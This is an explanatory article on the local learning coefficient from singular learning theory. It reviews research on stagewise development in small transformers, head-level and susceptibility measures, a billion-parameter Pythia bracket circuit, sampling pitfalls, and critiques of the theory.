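Estimating the local learning coefficient takes a lot of computation. In the best-known experiment, training a small language model took about 6 hours on one processor, and estimating its coefficient at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours.

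### A regression network that simplified

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that experiment in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They tracked the coefficient in two transformers: a language model with about 3 million parameters and a network with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression.

The regression network read a sequence of up to eight examples. For each example, it was given four numbers and had to predict a fifth, a weighted sum of the four plus noise. The weights changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer them from the earlier examples.

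Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages wherever the smoothed coefficient stopped rising or falling. The first four columns of the table show their results. The last column shows how much the estimate would have risen if the checkpoint's loss had changed as it did but the average loss of the sampled weights had not. With their setting of nβ = 66.7, a fall of 0.1 in the checkpoint's loss would raise the estimate by 6.67.

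| Training steps | Change in the network | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Change expected from the loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | Predicts zero whatever the context | −0.32 | +21.4 | +21.3 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns from the examples in the sequence | −2.21 | +149 | +147 |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many final-layer weights shrink | −0.07 | −12.3 | +4.7 |
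| 126,000 to 320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers | −0.05 | −44.1 | +3.3 |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | None found | −0.029 | +3.56 | +1.9 |

During the first 40,000 steps, the coefficient rose by almost exactly the amount expected from the loss, so it provided very little information beyond the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss.

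Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient did reveal a change that the loss curve missed. The loss landscape around the weights changed much more than the loss at the weights themselves, which fell by only 0.07 in one stage and 0.05 in the next. Those falls should have raised the estimated coefficient slightly, but it dropped by 12.3 and then by 44.1. Repeating the estimates with different random seeds gave an average standard deviation of 4.2.

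The researchers found a plausible cause in layer normalization, where each dimension of the activations has its own weight. Many of these weights shrank almost to zero in the final layer, and the network's prediction came to depend on a handful of dimensions. If one of these weights is exactly zero, the later weight for the same dimension has little or nothing to multiply, so it can vary more freely. By the counting rule, a fall of 44.1 in the learning coefficient equals about 88 ordinary weights becoming unused. Nothing in the training setup explicitly rewarded small weights, so the optimizer or the architecture caused the shrinking.

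Hoogland and colleagues present this as a conjecture. The weights became small but not exactly zero, and they don't know whether the shrinking accounts for the whole fall. One could test this by holding the layer-normalization weights at their step-40,000 values and continuing training. If the coefficient still fell, something else would be responsible.

The evidence for the other stages is mostly behavioural. Around step 1,000, the network's average squared prediction reached a minimum of 0.1. It was therefore predicting close to zero, which is the best guess for a network that ignores the context. Its predictions on later examples then improved relative to those on earlier ones. The researchers found no significant change after step 320,000.

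### Stages in a language model

The language model had two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers, and it was trained on about 5 billion tokens. For this model, nβ was 21.7.

| Training steps | Change in the network | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Change expected from the loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 | +50.6 |
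| 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common phrases | −1.22 | +22.5 | +26.5 |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen | −0.18 | −1.57 | +3.9 |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form | −0.40 | +8.62 | +8.7 |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | None found | −0.34 | +1.77 | +7.4 |

By step 900, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the frequencies of token pairs. The researchers had stronger evidence for the next stage because they tested it with an intervention. When they set the model's position signals to zero, its loss hardly changed at checkpoints before step 900 but rose by increasing amounts at later ones, which shows that the model had started to use position.

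The two parts of the induction circuit developed in overlapping stages between steps 6,500 and 17,000. Attention to the previous token rose first and kept rising, and the induction heads followed. But the boundaries don't show when the circuit began to form. The weights of the relevant heads had started to align with each other near step 900, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

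The small fall in the coefficient between steps 6,500 and 8,500 remains unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may be related to interaction between heads. The coefficient also fell in a one-layer model between steps 400 and 900, again without explanation. This model learned token pairs and began to use position at the same step as the two-layer model, but that step was the one-layer model's second stage boundary and the two-layer model's first, so the same development can occur at different points on the coefficient's curve.

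Most of these are matches in timing only, like the original match between induction heads and the bump in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and say they have not established a causal link.

### Drawing the boundaries

Whether a pause in the coefficient counts as a boundary depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how close to zero the slope must be, and whether the slope is measured against training steps or their logarithm. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge all four choices. Once they had made these choices, a program could find the boundaries without further judgement.

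The stages were also fairly consistent between runs. All five seeds of the regression network had the same five stages, and all five seeds of the language model had the first four. In three of the language-model runs, the last stage split in two.

This consistency makes it unlikely that the boundaries are noise, but it doesn't show that they are natural divisions in what the network learns. The researchers found the boundaries first, then looked for changes to explain each stage. Networks change in so many ways during training that a search through enough measurements would probably turn up something in any long interval. A fairer test would count how many internal changes start or stop near the real boundaries and compare that with the count near random ones.

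Hoogland and colleagues compared the coefficient with simpler measures of curvature. The sum of the curvatures in all directions and the largest single curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression network. These measures depend mainly on the steepest directions, whereas the coefficient is meant to reflect how many directions are nearly flat.

### From the whole network to its parts

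Like the loss, the coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so it can hide changes that offset each other. If one head becomes more complex while another becomes simpler by the same amount, the coefficient may stay flat. A turning point may indicate when to look for a change, but it doesn't identify a circuit or show that one formed.

*Differentiation and Specialization* refines the measurement by applying the coefficient to one part of a network or one kind of text. Researchers measure a single attention head by letting only that head's weights vary during sampling. They measure how the network handles computer code by calculating the loss on code alone.

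*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used this method on the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and then diverged. By the end, heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised common phrases. A low coefficient therefore doesn't mean a head is unimportant. The curves separate types of head, but researchers still have to study the heads' behaviour to learn what each type does.

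Susceptibilities connect parts of a network to particular pieces of text. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines them as the response of a component to a small change in the training data. For a component C and a token y that follows the context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

where w\* is the checkpoint, w is a sampled set of weights that differs from it only in C, L is the average loss, ℓ is the loss on y, and Cov is the covariance over the samples. Suppose that whenever random changes to a head raise the average loss, they raise the loss on "Lovelace" after a second "Ada" by even more. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps with that prediction.

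A network with 16 heads gives every token a list of 16 susceptibilities, and researchers can group tokens with similar lists. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that these patterns distinguished the heads in the induction circuit in four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model. They also revealed a structure nobody had noticed before. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable groups of tokens in the smallest Pythia model. About half matched features found with sparse autoencoders, a separate method for splitting activations into features. The groups remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

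Unlike a loss curve, this shows which tokens depend on which heads, but it doesn't show what the heads compute. For example, two heads might both help predict closing brackets, one by counting open brackets and the other by looking up the last one.

*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse. If they predict how a change in the data will affect a network's structure, researchers can look for the change that would produce a structure they want. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this to reward models, which score the answers of other language models and can favour an answer just because it is long. The method measures this bias, reweights the training examples to try to reduce it, and retrains the model. Because this kind of experiment changes the data and then checks the result, it can test a causal prediction in a way that matching curves can't. But a less biased model doesn't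 by itself show that the intended structure formed, because other internal changes could also reduce the bias.

### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Researchers have applied the coefficient and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion, but those studies had no independently identified circuit to compare the results with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied one for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

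The model's task was to close nested brackets in the right order, for example by completing "( [" with "] )". The researchers used ablations and other interventions to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers. As a check, they removed the directions in the activations that seemed to record which brackets were open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but removing random directions left it near 60%. They identified the circuit before comparing it with geometric measurements at all 154 checkpoints.

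The usual sampling method worked badly. With the settings from their main sweep, it typically moved each weight by nearly five times its normal size. When they sampled all the weights of the final model, the resulting models could no longer do the task. The loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, almost the 10.83 nats from giving every token the same probability.

As a result, the estimate for the whole model mostly mirrored the loss, with a correlation of about -0.99 between the two across checkpoints. If the sampled weights always perform about as badly as guessing, the estimate can rise only when the loss at the checkpoint falls. The same explanation would fit the regression network's first 40,000 steps. But most of the pattern in Pythia came from early training, and the assumption of a constant sampled loss fitted much less well after step 2,000.

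Ji and colleagues also tried the main software library's standard settings. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although the true coefficient can't be negative. Pulling the samples strongly enough towards the checkpoint kept the predictions intact, but it overwhelmed the effect of the loss, so the samples carried almost no information about the model.

They therefore restricted their measurements to weights that hardly changed the model's predictions. For each component, they compared two geometric measures with the effect of ablating it. The first, total curvature, adds up how steeply the predictions change in every direction. The second counts the constrained directions and is closer to the learning coefficient.

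Changes in total curvature between consecutive checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance, after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced the component's own importance with the median for the whole model, so total curvature mostly followed a trend shared by all the components.

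The count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for its own importance and 0.13 for the median. It did worst on the circuit the researchers had identified, where the correlation was 0.09 across 26 components, compared with 0.47 across the other 118. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more important by having larger effects along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't raise a count of directions.

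At the end of training, a separate estimate of the coefficient ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The test covers one model and one artificial task, which the model did only moderately well. It is still the most demanding comparison so far, and it gives little reason to believe the coefficient can show when a circuit forms in a large language model.

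### How much depends on the sampling settings

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways sampling can fail. If the gradient steps are too large, the estimates explode. If the steps are too small, the sampling doesn't explore enough to settle on a value. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the weights move to a better solution and the estimate becomes negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier.

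They tuned the settings on the final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier ones. They also used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curves without changing their overall shape. These precautions help more with comparisons within one training run than with comparisons between studies. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a follow-up on similar regression networks, lists the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint as 0.01, compared with 13.3 in the original.

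Researchers can check a sampling method on networks whose coefficients are known exactly. *From Global to Local* (2025) built such a benchmark from deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. Methods that adapted their step sizes did better on it. A method that does well on this benchmark could still fail on a transformer, whose exact coefficient nobody knows.

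A more basic difficulty is that the definition assumes a local minimum, and a network mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates anyway and say that explaining why is an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects to the "ad-hoc localizing term" that holds the samples near the checkpoint. It proposes measuring how far the network's predictions move from the checkpoint's predictions instead of how much its loss rises. Every checkpoint is then a minimum of the measure, because the distance is zero there and can't be negative. Ji and colleagues also used a measure of this kind.

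### Objections to the theory

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent follows a single set of weights. The difference matters most for the regression network's late stages, when the coefficient fell but the loss hardly changed. Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not be expected to settle on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions in the first place. The theory therefore doesn't yet explain the stages in which the coefficient was most informative.

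The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's exact results may not apply to realistic networks at all. They hold when the number of parameters is fixed and the amount of data grows without limit, but large networks may need an impossible amount of data to get close to that limit. The coefficient is also sensitive to tiny details of the loss. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has a coefficient of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But the volume shrinks as if the coefficient were 1/4 until ε falls below about 0.00000002, which is too small a difference in loss for any practical measurement of a network to detect.

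Ji and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their count of constrained directions never stabilized. It roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in the measurement's sensitivity, and later grew even faster. There was no clear gap between directions that mattered and those that didn't, so the count depended on the cutoff the researchers chose.

The essay praises several of the experiments and suggests describing the results in the language of physics, as measurements of how a system responds to disturbance at a certain scale. On this view, a fall of 44.1 in the regression network is still a real finding about how the network responds to noise, even if it isn't a difference between two true learning coefficients.

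*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* disputes that the theory explains why neural networks generalise well to new data. The coefficient measures how complex a function is for a particular network to represent, and someone could design a model in which an implausible function has a lower coefficient than a natural one. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the theory agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise so well, and the critic agreed that it would probably help with understanding sudden changes during training. A falling coefficient also isn't reliable evidence that a network has learned a better general rule. Between steps 40,000 and 126,000, the regression network's coefficient fell and its loss on typical sequences improved slightly, but it got worse on inputs larger than those it usually saw in training.
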